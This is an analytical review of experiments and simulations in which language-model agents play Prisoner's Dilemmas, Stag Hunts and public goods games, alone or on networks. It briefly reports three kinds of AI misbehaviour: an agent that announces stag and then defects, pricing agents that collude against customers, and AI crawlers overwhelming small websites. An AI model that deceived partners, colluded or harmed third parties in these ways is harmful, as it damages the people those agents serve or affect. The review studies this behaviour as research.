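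Copies of the same model, or models with similar training, may tend to make the same decisions. Kundu and colleagues tested whether agents would use information about this similarity. Before a one-round game, they told each agent how similar, as a percentage, the other's decision-making was to its own, that both were trying to maximise their own points and that both had received this message.

Their analysis shows why similarity could matter differently in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. Suppose two players would normally both defect, but if one switched to cooperation, the other would switch too with probability s. Switching then gives a player R with probability s and S otherwise, so it pays if

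s > (P − S)/(R − S)

In their Prisoner's Dilemma, s has to be above 1/2. In their Stag Hunt, a shared stag is worth 5, a hare is always worth 3 and hunting stag alone is worth nothing, so s has to be above 3/5.

The games differ more if both players already cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who switches to defection gets 3 if her partner keeps cooperating and 1 if he switches too. If he switches with probability s, she averages 3 − 2s. Cooperation gives her 2, so it is stable only if s is above 1/2. In the Stag Hunt, a player who deserts gets 3 instead of 5, whatever her partner does. Players therefore need to be similar to sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the Stag Hunt they need similarity only to escape from mutual hare hunting.

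A player who cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma because her partner is similar to her must also treat her own choice as evidence of what her partner will choose. Evidential decision theory allows this reasoning, but it is disputed. Causal decision theory counts only what her choice causes, so under it she should defect even against an exact copy of herself.

In the Stag Hunt, both theories allow a player to use similarity as ordinary information about her partner. If she is inclined to hunt stag, a similar partner probably is too, so she has more reason to do it, and less if her partner is very different. But if she is inclined to hunt hare, learning that her partner thinks like her makes her more confident in choosing hare.

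In the Prisoner's Dilemma, six of the nine models always defected at 0 per cent similarity to their partner, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity, but never at 100 per cent. One of its answers at 100 per cent included the argument that an identical partner would also see that defection is dominant, so both would defect.

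In the Stag Hunt, the models' behaviour changed mainly at low similarity scores, which made them less willing to hunt stag. At any score below 80 per cent, Claude Haiku 4.5 hunted stag less often than when the prompt did not mention similarity, but still at least half the time.

The models contributed less in a three-player public goods game with r = 1.5 than the analysis predicts. A contributor loses half a point on its own contribution, but if each of the other two players follows with probability s, it gains s points on average. Contributing therefore pays if s is above 1/2, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 never contributed more than 42 per cent of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never contributed. Kundu and colleagues note that at 50 per cent similarity, both partners would follow only a quarter of the time. This shouldn't matter in a linear game, where a player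 benefits from each contribution separately.

These games appear in many textbooks, so the models could be repeating answers from their training text. They seemed to recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma. When the prompt ranked the outcomes without giving payoffs, the models usually filled in the standard numbers and reasoned from those.

But recognition can't explain all their choices. When Kundu and colleagues raised R to 5 and T to 6, the value of s needed for cooperation fell from 50 to 20 per cent, and with R = 10 and T = 11 it fell to 10 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 then cooperated nearly all the time once the score reached a threshold between 10 and 30 per cent. Multiplying all the original payoffs by 3 or 10, which leaves the required value at 50 per cent, made little difference. With more reasoning, Gemini also followed the calculation more closely, switching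 more sharply from defection to cooperation.

Wording mattered more for some models than for others. When the prompt gave the agents' percentage difference instead of their similarity, Gemini behaved much as before, but Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero, and Claude Haiku 4.5 always defected.

Many models also relied on uninformative scores. Gemini and Claude cooperated when scores were high, even if the prompt said that the scores came from random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored such scores, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent.

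Scores calculated from the models' real answers to moral dilemmas led to an average payoff of 1.73, compared with 2 for mutual cooperation. When the scores came from answers to expert-level exam questions, the average was 1.02, barely more than the 1 point for mutual defection.

### Stag Hunts in which hare is the safer bet

Kundu and colleagues ran the Stag Hunt on five of the nine models, and all five hunted stag at high rates when the prompt said nothing about similarity. All five had almost always defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and GPT-5.4 mini had done so whatever its similarity score. A model's play in the Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore a poor predictor of its play in a Stag Hunt.

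The tipping point in this Stag Hunt is 60 per cent, so hare is the safer choice and the models faced a fairly hard case. The closest game in Dal Bó and colleagues' experiment had a tipping point of 62 per cent, and fewer than half of the students hunted stag in the first round. But because Kundu and colleagues used only one set of payoffs for the Stag Hunt, their results don't show whether models would hunt stag less often as the tipping point rises, as people do, or whether they recognise the game and choose its best-known good outcome.

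Other recent Stag Hunts with language models are at least as hard. Affonso used two versions for pairs. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) has a hunt that needs all four agents. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) places agents on networks and has a hunt that needs all ten. For these larger hunts, the last column shows how likely each of the other agents must be to hunt stag if they decide independently.

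| Study | Hunters needed | Shared stag | Hare | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kundu and colleagues | 2 | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Affonso, standard | 2 | 4 | 3 beside a stag hunter, 2 beside a hare hunter | 67% |
| Affonso, risky | 2 | 5 | 4 beside a stag hunter, 3 beside a hare hunter | 75% |
| *Byzantine Cheap Talk* | 4 | 10 | 3 | 67% |
| *Steering Emergent Behavior* | 10 | 20 | 12 | 94% |

Hare is the safer bet in all five games. In *NetworkGames*, by contrast, the tipping point is only 33 per cent, so stag was already the safer bet. These figures show what an agent should do given its expectations. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) points out that theories of how players settle on an equilibrium don't establish that language models form expectations the way the theories assume.

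Affonso's study scored coordination by whether players made the same choice, so two hare hunters count as a success just as two stag hunters do. The results therefore don't show how often models hunted stag. The models' average scores of 62 to 85 per cent also cover other coordination games, so models with similar scores could play the Stag Hunt very differently.

Prompts can also make coordinating on stag look easier than it is. Affonso used random letters for the options and Kundu and colleagues used neutral labels, but the prompts in *Byzantine Cheap Talk* and *Steering Emergent Behavior* call the game a stag hunt. The prompt in *Steering Emergent Behavior* also states that everyone earns far more when the group coordinates on stag, so an agent that chooses stag may be following a hint.

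Communication can make a large difference to how groups of agents play, as it does with people. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) tested a Stag Hunt with four agents. Agents from four different model families never cooperated when they couldn't communicate. Agents from the same family cooperated 52 per cent of the time without messages, and every time when each could send a single word. Agents soon settled on "stag" as the signal. Similar training may therefore help agents coordinate, but it was far less reliable than a one-word message.

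### Paying to avoid a shared loss

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five models on the collective-risk game that Milinski's group had used with people, with the amounts doubled. Each of six agents started with 40 units and could give 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. Together they had to give 120 or risk losing what they had kept. Each agent saw what the others had contributed.

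Reaching the target is again worthwhile only if the risk is above 50 per cent. If each agent gives either an equal share of 20 or nothing, all six must contribute to reach the target. At a risk of 90 per cent, contributing is worthwhile only if there is more than a 1 in 9 chance that all five others will contribute, or about a 64 per cent chance for each of them. At a risk of 70 per cent, the chance for each must be above 84 per cent. Even at high risk, giving nothing is the safer choice for an agent that doesn't know what the others will do. In practice, the agents can watch each other's contributions and stop early.

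When six copies of the same model played together, four of the five models gave about 20 units each at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also gave when there was no risk, although giving could then only lower their payoffs. Huynh and colleagues had first told the agents that the group "must" reach its target, hinted at an equal split and never stated the agent's goal. They therefore tried a neutral prompt, and another that added that only the agent's own final payoff mattered.

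| Model | First prompt, no risk | Goal stated, no risk | Goal stated, 10% risk | Goal stated, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Neutral wording alone changed little, but stating the goal greatly reduced contributions at zero risk for three of the four models that had contributed. With the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk and its full share at high risk. Claude and Gemini still gave a full share at a risk of 10 per cent, where an agent can expect to end up with 36 units by keeping everything and 20 by giving its full share. A strong dislike of risk could explain this, but not the contributions at zero risk.

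Under the first prompt, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna didn't change their contributions as the risk changed, but an inability to work out the payoffs doesn't seem to be the main reason. When the researchers asked in separate prompts which plan paid more, the models mostly gave the right answer and changed it as the risk changed.

The models responded to what other players did, but rarely in the way that would have earned them the most. Huynh and colleagues placed one model with five scripted players who either all gave nothing or all gave 4 units every round. The model's best reply in both cases was to give nothing, because the target was out of reach in the first and the other players reached it alone in the second. Claude gave 8 units when the others gave nothing and 15 when they gave 4 a round, much like a conditional cooperator. GPT-5.6 Luna gave less when the others gave more, dropping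 from 8.5 units to 4.5, which is closer to free-riding. Qwen gave 30 units when the others gave nothing.

Some early contributions make sense, because there is no way to tell at the start that the partners will never change. Contributing makes no sense once the outcome is certain, yet Qwen gave another 12 units after the pot could no longer reach the target, and Grok gave 11. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna gave almost nothing at that stage.

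In another condition, the five scripted players each gave 2 units a round, so whether the group reached the target depended on the model. The model's best reply was to give its share only if the risk was above 50 per cent, but none of the five models changed its total contribution by more than 2 units between low and high risk. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained between 69 and 92 per cent of the variation in contributions, and the level of risk explained at most 5 per cent. If the models had always given their best reply, risk would have explained half of the variation.

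One member could make a group of different models fail. Six copies of Gemini always reached the target by giving exactly 2 units each per round, but five copies of Gemini and one of Qwen reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually gave 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the last. Claude gave slightly more than its share, which left its groups with enough extra to cover the missing contribution.

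The experiment used five recent models, each from a different company, of the kind a business might run in large numbers. It covered only one game, in English, played ten times per condition.

Huynh and colleagues also used the payoffs from these games to simulate populations in which agents copy those that earn more, under the Fermi rule. In a population of six, all playing in one group, imitation favoured Qwen, because the member who gives least always earns more than the others. At 90 per cent risk, groups reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent if the researchers picked a model at random. In a population of 30 with randomly formed groups, imitation favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, because agents compared their earnings across many groups. The change from Qwen to Gemini came at a population of only seven or eight.

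## AI agents on networks, and what the choice of game implies for them

In Huynh and colleagues' simulations, Qwen or Gemini took over because agents copied whoever earned more. Many of the results about networks also depend on the assumption that agents do this. But in most experiments that put language models on networks, agents see what their contacts did but not what they earned, so they can't copy the successful ones.

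### Experiments with language models on networks

In *NetworkGames*, Xuan Qiu placed 50 copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, on networks where each agent had about four contacts. The prompt gave each agent one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types, its past games with the contact it was about to play, and the share of its contacts that had cooperated in the last round. Agents could cooperate with some contacts and not others. The table shows the share of links on which both agents cooperated over 20 rounds.

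| Network | Clustering | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Snowdrift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four contacts each | 0.09 | 48% | 59% | 57% |
| Small-world, few long links | 0.34 | 46% | 56% | 48% |
| Small-world, many long links | 0.14 | 37% | 52% | 44% |
| Scale-free | 0.26 | 42% | 51% | 50% |

The network with the most cooperation had the least clustering of the four, so Qiu's suggestion that tight clusters protect cooperators and long-distance links expose them can't explain the results. Chance played a large part. When Qiu repeated the Prisoner's Dilemma with other random networks and personality assignments, cooperation on the first network ranged from 48 to 65 per cent, a wider gap than between the best and worst networks in the table. The first three networks kept the same order each time, though.

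The network seems to have affected cooperation only through the statement in the prompt about how many contacts had cooperated. When Qiu removed that statement, cooperation fell to between 23 and 25 per cent on all four networks, and the differences between them disappeared.

The study's most striking claim is that the traits of a few hubs can raise cooperation from 28 to 67 per cent. The lower figure comes from a scale-free network where the five best-connected agents all had a commanding, goal-driven personality, and the higher figure from the same network when they were all sociable and considerate. With personalities assigned at random, cooperation was 44 per cent, so considerate hubs added 24 percentage points. On two other random networks they added 14 and 6. Part of the effect is arithmetic, because a hub that defects removes all its links from the count of mutual cooperation even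 if no other agent changes its behaviour.

The choice of game had little effect on how often Qiu's agents cooperated. In pairs, they cooperated 49 per cent of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 53 per cent in both the Stag Hunt and Snowdrift. Stag was the safer choice in this Stag Hunt, yet the average payoff implies that one agent hunted stag while the other hunted hare in about 40 per cent of rounds. Over 20 rounds with the same partner, agents that learned from each other's moves should mostly have ended up making the same choice. Personality mattered far more than the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the personality types described as guided by feeling cooperated 76 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for those guided by thinking.

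A more demanding test is to compare language models with people on the same network. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment on high-school students in Aragón with language models in place of the students, using the original grid and uneven network. They tried nine models on the grid and continued with a version of Llama 4 because its average was closest to the students'. A good fit on the grid therefore partly reflects that choice.

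| | Students, grid | Llama 4, grid | Students, uneven network | Llama 4, uneven network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cooperation | 37% | 29% | 40% | 31% |
| Spread between individuals (standard deviation) | 17 points | 7 points | 16 points | 15 points |

Like the students, the agents cooperated less over the first rounds and then settled down, and hubs gave them no clear advantage. But their decision rules were different. On the grid, agents that had just defected responded to cooperating contacts in the opposite way to the students. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players brought some of the averages closer to the students', but the decision rules still didn't match. A model that reproduces the average with the wrong decision rules may give a wrong prediction once the payoffs or the network change. The prompt also told the agents that they were playing with people, and Ferraz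 de Arruda and colleagues report that this affected their behaviour substantially.

In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026), agents could change their contacts. Eight agents played 16 rounds, and each could pay 5 cents per contact to give every contact 10 cents. When four small models shared a network, Mistral cooperated at least 94 per cent of the time and Phi3 at most 37 per cent. The type of network mattered less, with overall cooperation at 66 per cent on a small-world network, 70 per cent on a scale-free one and 76 per cent on a random one.

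Fardnia and colleagues attribute the difference to the random links, but the random network began with only 2.5 contacts per agent, compared with 6.25 on the small-world network. An agent with fewer contacts pays less to cooperate, which could explain the difference just as well. The wording of the prompt had a larger effect than the network. Cooperation was 65 per cent with a neutral prompt, 93 per cent with one about the wealth of society, and 89 per cent with one about the agent's own wealth. Even an agent concerned with its own wealth has a reason to cooperate, because if it defects it may lose contacts who would have paid it later.

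### When agents can see more of each other

Operators can often control what agents see, even if they can't change which agents do business together. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Sepehr Ilami and Babak Heydari had ten copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B play as one group for 20 rounds. Every agent learned the group's total result, but the researchers varied how many of the others' individual choices each agent could see.

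Judging by the group's earnings in a linear public goods game with r = 5, agents gave about 13 of their 20 tokens when they saw only the total contribution, but about 6 when they saw each agent's contribution. Contributions also depended on how the links were arranged. With 40 links, agents gave about 12 tokens if a few agents were hubs, but only 7 if the group was split into two tightly connected halves joined by a bridge.

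Tight groups protect cooperators in many of the simulations because players copy contacts who earn more. Ilami and Heydari's agents saw only actions and moved towards the ones they saw, so they gave less when the agents they observed gave little. The researchers suggest that low contributions became entrenched within each half, but they could not test this separately from other explanations with four arrangements of a single model.

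In the Stag Hunt, where a successful hunt needed all ten agents, neither the number of links nor their arrangement had a statistically significant effect. The network with two tight halves had the highest average earnings, close to what a group earns by always hunting stag. Without links, groups earned only about half of the possible gain from switching from hare to stag. In one condition, where agents got most of their information late, they earned less on average than if everyone had always hunted hare, because they kept joining stag hunts that failed. These results contradict Ilami and Heydari's description of the game as one in which agents coordinate under almost any conditions.

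### What changes an agent's strategy

At least three processes could serve as the update rule for AI agents. An agent can respond to what it sees during a conversation, a developer can retrain the model, or operators can copy the prompts and models of agents that do well. These processes can lead the same population to different outcomes.

Suppose 1,000 agents form a ring, each with three contacts on either side. The agents on one half of the ring cooperate and the rest defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs R, T, P and S are 3, 4, 1 and 0. In the Stag Hunt they are 4, 3, 3 and 0, the values Skyrms uses.

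| What changes the agents | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent gives the best reply to its contacts' last moves | all defect | all hunt hare |
| Each operator copies the best-paid of its agent's contacts | half still cooperate | all hunt stag |
| Operators copy better-paid agents anywhere, and contacts change at random every round | all defect | all hunt hare |
| One company runs every agent and keeps whichever setting earns the most in total | all cooperate | all hunt stag |

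The second and third rows differ because clusters form when an agent copies a contact and keeps the same neighbours. An operator who reads a public ranking of the best prompts can copy an agent that the operator's own agent will never meet. Rules such as b/c > k depend on clusters, so they seem to be a poor guide to markets where operators copy this way, though nobody has tested this on deployed agents.

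Most of the experiments above measure learning within a conversation, which neither copying nor best reply describes very well. Models imitate actions they can see, follow the personality in their prompt and react to how the prompt describes the situation, so their behaviour is hard to derive from the payoffs.

In 2017, well before language models became common players, Leibo and colleagues trained agents by trial and error in two simple video games. In one, agents gathered apples and could temporarily remove a rival from the game. In the other, two wolves hunted prey, and both earned more if they were close together when they caught it. Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in the first game and cooperated more in the second, so greater ability helped them pursue whatever the game rewarded.

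In the same year Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer showed, in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, that groups were more likely to learn to hunt stag when one agent was trained to value its partner's reward as well as its own. Skyrms's payoffs show why. An agent that counts its partner's payoff equally with its own gets 8 from a shared stag, 6 if both hunt hare and 3 if they choose differently. It should hunt stag if the chance that its partner will do so is above 37.5 per cent, whereas a selfish agent needs a chance above 75 per cent. Once it hunts stag reliably, a selfish partner does best to hunt stag too.

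The same change would achieve much less in a linear public goods game. With five players and r = 3, one such agent would always contribute and lose 0.4 each round, and the other four would still earn more by free-riding.

Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality*, studied learners that respond imperfectly to payoffs. They proved that when these agents play Stag Hunts on a network where each has the same number of contacts, perfect coordination becomes more likely as that number rises. They also found that perfect coordination in their model was most reliable when links were spread evenly rather than concentrated in hubs.

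The evolutionary models best fit the case where operators copy successful agents. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 agents play the Donor Game for ten generations. The richer half of each generation survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Vallinder and Hughes compare this to users replacing agents that do badly, or to companies changing the agents' prompts and models. Agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to cooperate, while those based on Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o did not.

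*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each chose one of three models and told it to write either a selfish or a public-spirited strategy. Under the Fermi rule, users then copied others with higher payoffs. In the larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone received low payoffs.

The payoffs help to explain this. In Willis and colleagues' public goods game, r was 2, so a contributor got back half the stake in a group of four but only 3 per cent of it in a group of 64. In another of their games, half the group had to contribute, at a cost of 1 each, for every member to receive 2. In a single round of that game, contributing raises an agent's expected payoff only if its contribution has more than a 50 per cent chance of deciding the result. In randomly formed groups, that chance is at most 44 per cent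 with four members and about 10 per cent with 64. Contributing in a single round therefore loses on average at both group sizes, but the loss is much smaller in the group of four, so strategies that respond to earlier rounds have less to make up.

Selection can change a population of AI agents even when no individual agent learns. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave arithmetic problems to 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents had no memory, and the researchers never told them how they earned money or whether their answers were right. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new agent whose prompt was an altered copy of a profitable agent's. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent over 25 rounds. In a market that charged agents for each token (a fragment of text) they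 produced, accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent, because prompts that led to short answers also led to wrong ones. The agents weren't playing a social dilemma, but the result suggests that testing how one agent reasons may not predict how a population will change.

### Finding out which game a deployment is

Operators rarely have a payoff table, but they can often run a trial or a simulation. The definitions of greed and fear suggest two tests. In the first, all agents cooperate, then one switches to defection. If that agent gains, there is a temptation to free-ride. In the second, all agents defect, then one switches to cooperation. If the agent that switches loses in both tests, the game is a Stag Hunt. If it gains in the first and loses in the second, the game may be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

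With more than two agents, these tests can miss a provision point. In the earlier example with five players and a provision point of three, a lone defector gains and a lone contributor loses, as in a linear public goods game. Only a trial with two other contributors would show that a third gains by joining them. The operator therefore needs to test some intermediate numbers of contributors too.

Willis and colleagues describe a likely case of free-riding, in which many users' assistants share an online service with limited capacity. Each assistant does better for its own user by sending more requests, but if too many do so, the service slows down for everyone. Willis and colleagues also mention real cases in which AI crawlers collecting training data overwhelmed small websites that host code.

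Their third game, in which agents harvest a shared resource that regrows, shows why a test should run for more than one round. In a group of four, restrained agents each take 2 units per round, and the stock recovers fully. If one agent harvests intensively for a single round, it takes 4 units. The stock then needs several rounds to recover, even if all four agents return to restraint, and each of them loses about 0.7 units in total during the recovery. The agent that took more is still about 1.3 units ahead, while the group has lost about 0.8. A one-round test would show the agent's gain but no loss for the others.

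The result also depends on whether the operator chooses single moves or whole strategies. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, asked four models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a Prisoner's Dilemma of 1,000 rounds, repeating the design of *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025). These are the average payoffs per round for two of the sets:

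| Strategies written by | Two cooperative | Aggressive against cooperative | Two aggressive | Cooperative against aggressive | Choice between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard prompt | 2.98 | 1.89 | 1.00 | 1.89 | Harmony |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, game disguised as a real situation | 2.57 | 1.80 | 1.29 | 0.99 | Stag Hunt, tipping point 28% |

Every round is a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a user choosing between Claude's strategies has no reason to pick an aggressive one. With Gemini's strategies, the better choice depends on what other users have picked. Zúñiga Bolívar simulated populations of 12 whose members copied successful strategies. When eight of the 12 started out aggressive, aggressive strategies took over in 12 per cent of runs with Claude's strategies and 65 per cent with Gemini's. When only four started out aggressive, the figures were 2 and 24 per cent.

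Such tests are needed even when a paper names its game, because the name can be inaccurate. Fardnia and colleagues call theirs a public goods game, but each payment benefits one contact, so it is a set of two-person Prisoner's Dilemmas. An agent can therefore drop a defector without hurting its other contacts.

The 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, makes a related distinction between miscoordination, in which agents with shared goals fail to cooperate, and conflict, in which their goals differ. The Stag Hunt is closer to miscoordination, and free-riding is closer to conflict. The report's third category is collusion, in which agents cooperate in a way that harms others. Pricing agents that keep prices high together pass any test of cooperation, but their customers would be better off if the agents defected.

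### Why identical agents can agree on the worse outcome

Copies of one model can coordinate more easily if they tend to make the same choice, but that choice may be hare. Suppose a hunt needs ten agents and each hunts stag 90 per cent of the time. If they choose independently, all ten hunt stag in only 35 per cent of rounds. If they always make the same choice, they all hunt stag in 90 per cent. But if each hunts stag only 10 per cent of the time and they always choose alike, they all hunt hare in 90 per cent of rounds, and in those rounds no agent sees a successful stag hunt that might lead it to switch.

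Copies of a model don't always choose alike, either. Ilami and Heydari's ten agents ran on the same model with the same instructions, but some hunted stag while others hunted hare. The researchers had set the model to vary its answers at random, and the agents' histories then diverged.

Shared models also weaken the assumption that rare mistakes are independent. In the earlier example, 100 hare hunters who made independent mistakes would take about 10⁵⁴ rounds to switch to stag. If all 100 hunters run on one model, a single update could switch them all at once. An update that makes the model slightly more cautious could also end a stag hunt that had worked for years. This is an inference from the theory, but it suggests that developers should test an update on a whole population of agents before they release it.

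### Reassurance for a Stag Hunt, new incentives for free-riding

In a Stag Hunt, agents need a good reason to expect the others to cooperate, and *Byzantine Cheap Talk* shows how easily they can lose it. Four agents could each send one word before a hunt that needed all of them. When the agents were told in the prompt that they would see only their two neighbours' messages, all four hunted stag in 5 per cent of rounds. When the same messages were hidden without the agents being told, all four hunted stag in every round. The second prompt also left out the number of players, so the agents may not have realised that a message was missing.

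Withholding information from agents worked only because the others did hunt stag. In another condition, one agent always announced stag and then hunted hare. The other agents hunted stag 98 per cent of the time in the first round and 43 per cent in the second. Agents from models that tended to keep trying stag earned 0.45 points a round, while those from models that usually gave up on it for good earned 2.42. Operators would therefore do better to give agents assurances the agents can check, such as a record of each agent's past actions or a commitment that an agent cannot break.

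An operator can also insure agents against the risk of hunting stag alone. With Skyrms's payoffs, guaranteeing 2 points to any agent that does so lowers the tipping point from 75 to 50 per cent. If the guarantee leads everyone to hunt stag, the operator never has to pay.

Insurance of this kind doesn't stop free-riding in a linear public goods game, where an agent loses by contributing even if it is certain that the others will contribute. With five players and r = 3, the operator would have to pay a bonus of slightly more than 0.4 for each contribution. When everyone contributes, the bonuses would total just over 2 points a round, out of a net gain of 10, and the operator would have to keep paying them for as long as the game lasted. A fine of the same size costs the operator nothing if all agents comply, but the operator must be able to tell who has contributed. In Willis and colleagues'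 games, agents are anonymous and see only how many others cooperated, so they could not enforce such a fine themselves.

Making every agent's contributions public may not discourage free-riding. Ilami and Heydari's agents gave less than half as much when they could see everyone's contributions, perhaps because nothing happened to those who gave little. Making contributions public is more likely to help if agents can act on what they see, by cutting ties with a free-rider or fining it.

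Persuasion is another possible remedy, but its effect may also depend on the game. In *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, De Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) simulated a language model sending persuasive messages to 80 agents on a scale-free network. Cooperation reached 87 per cent without limits on the messages and 77 per cent with rules against frightening or misleading ones. The agents had no payoffs and cooperated according to a fixed formula, so the simulation can't show whether they would keep cooperating when defection gives a higher payoff.
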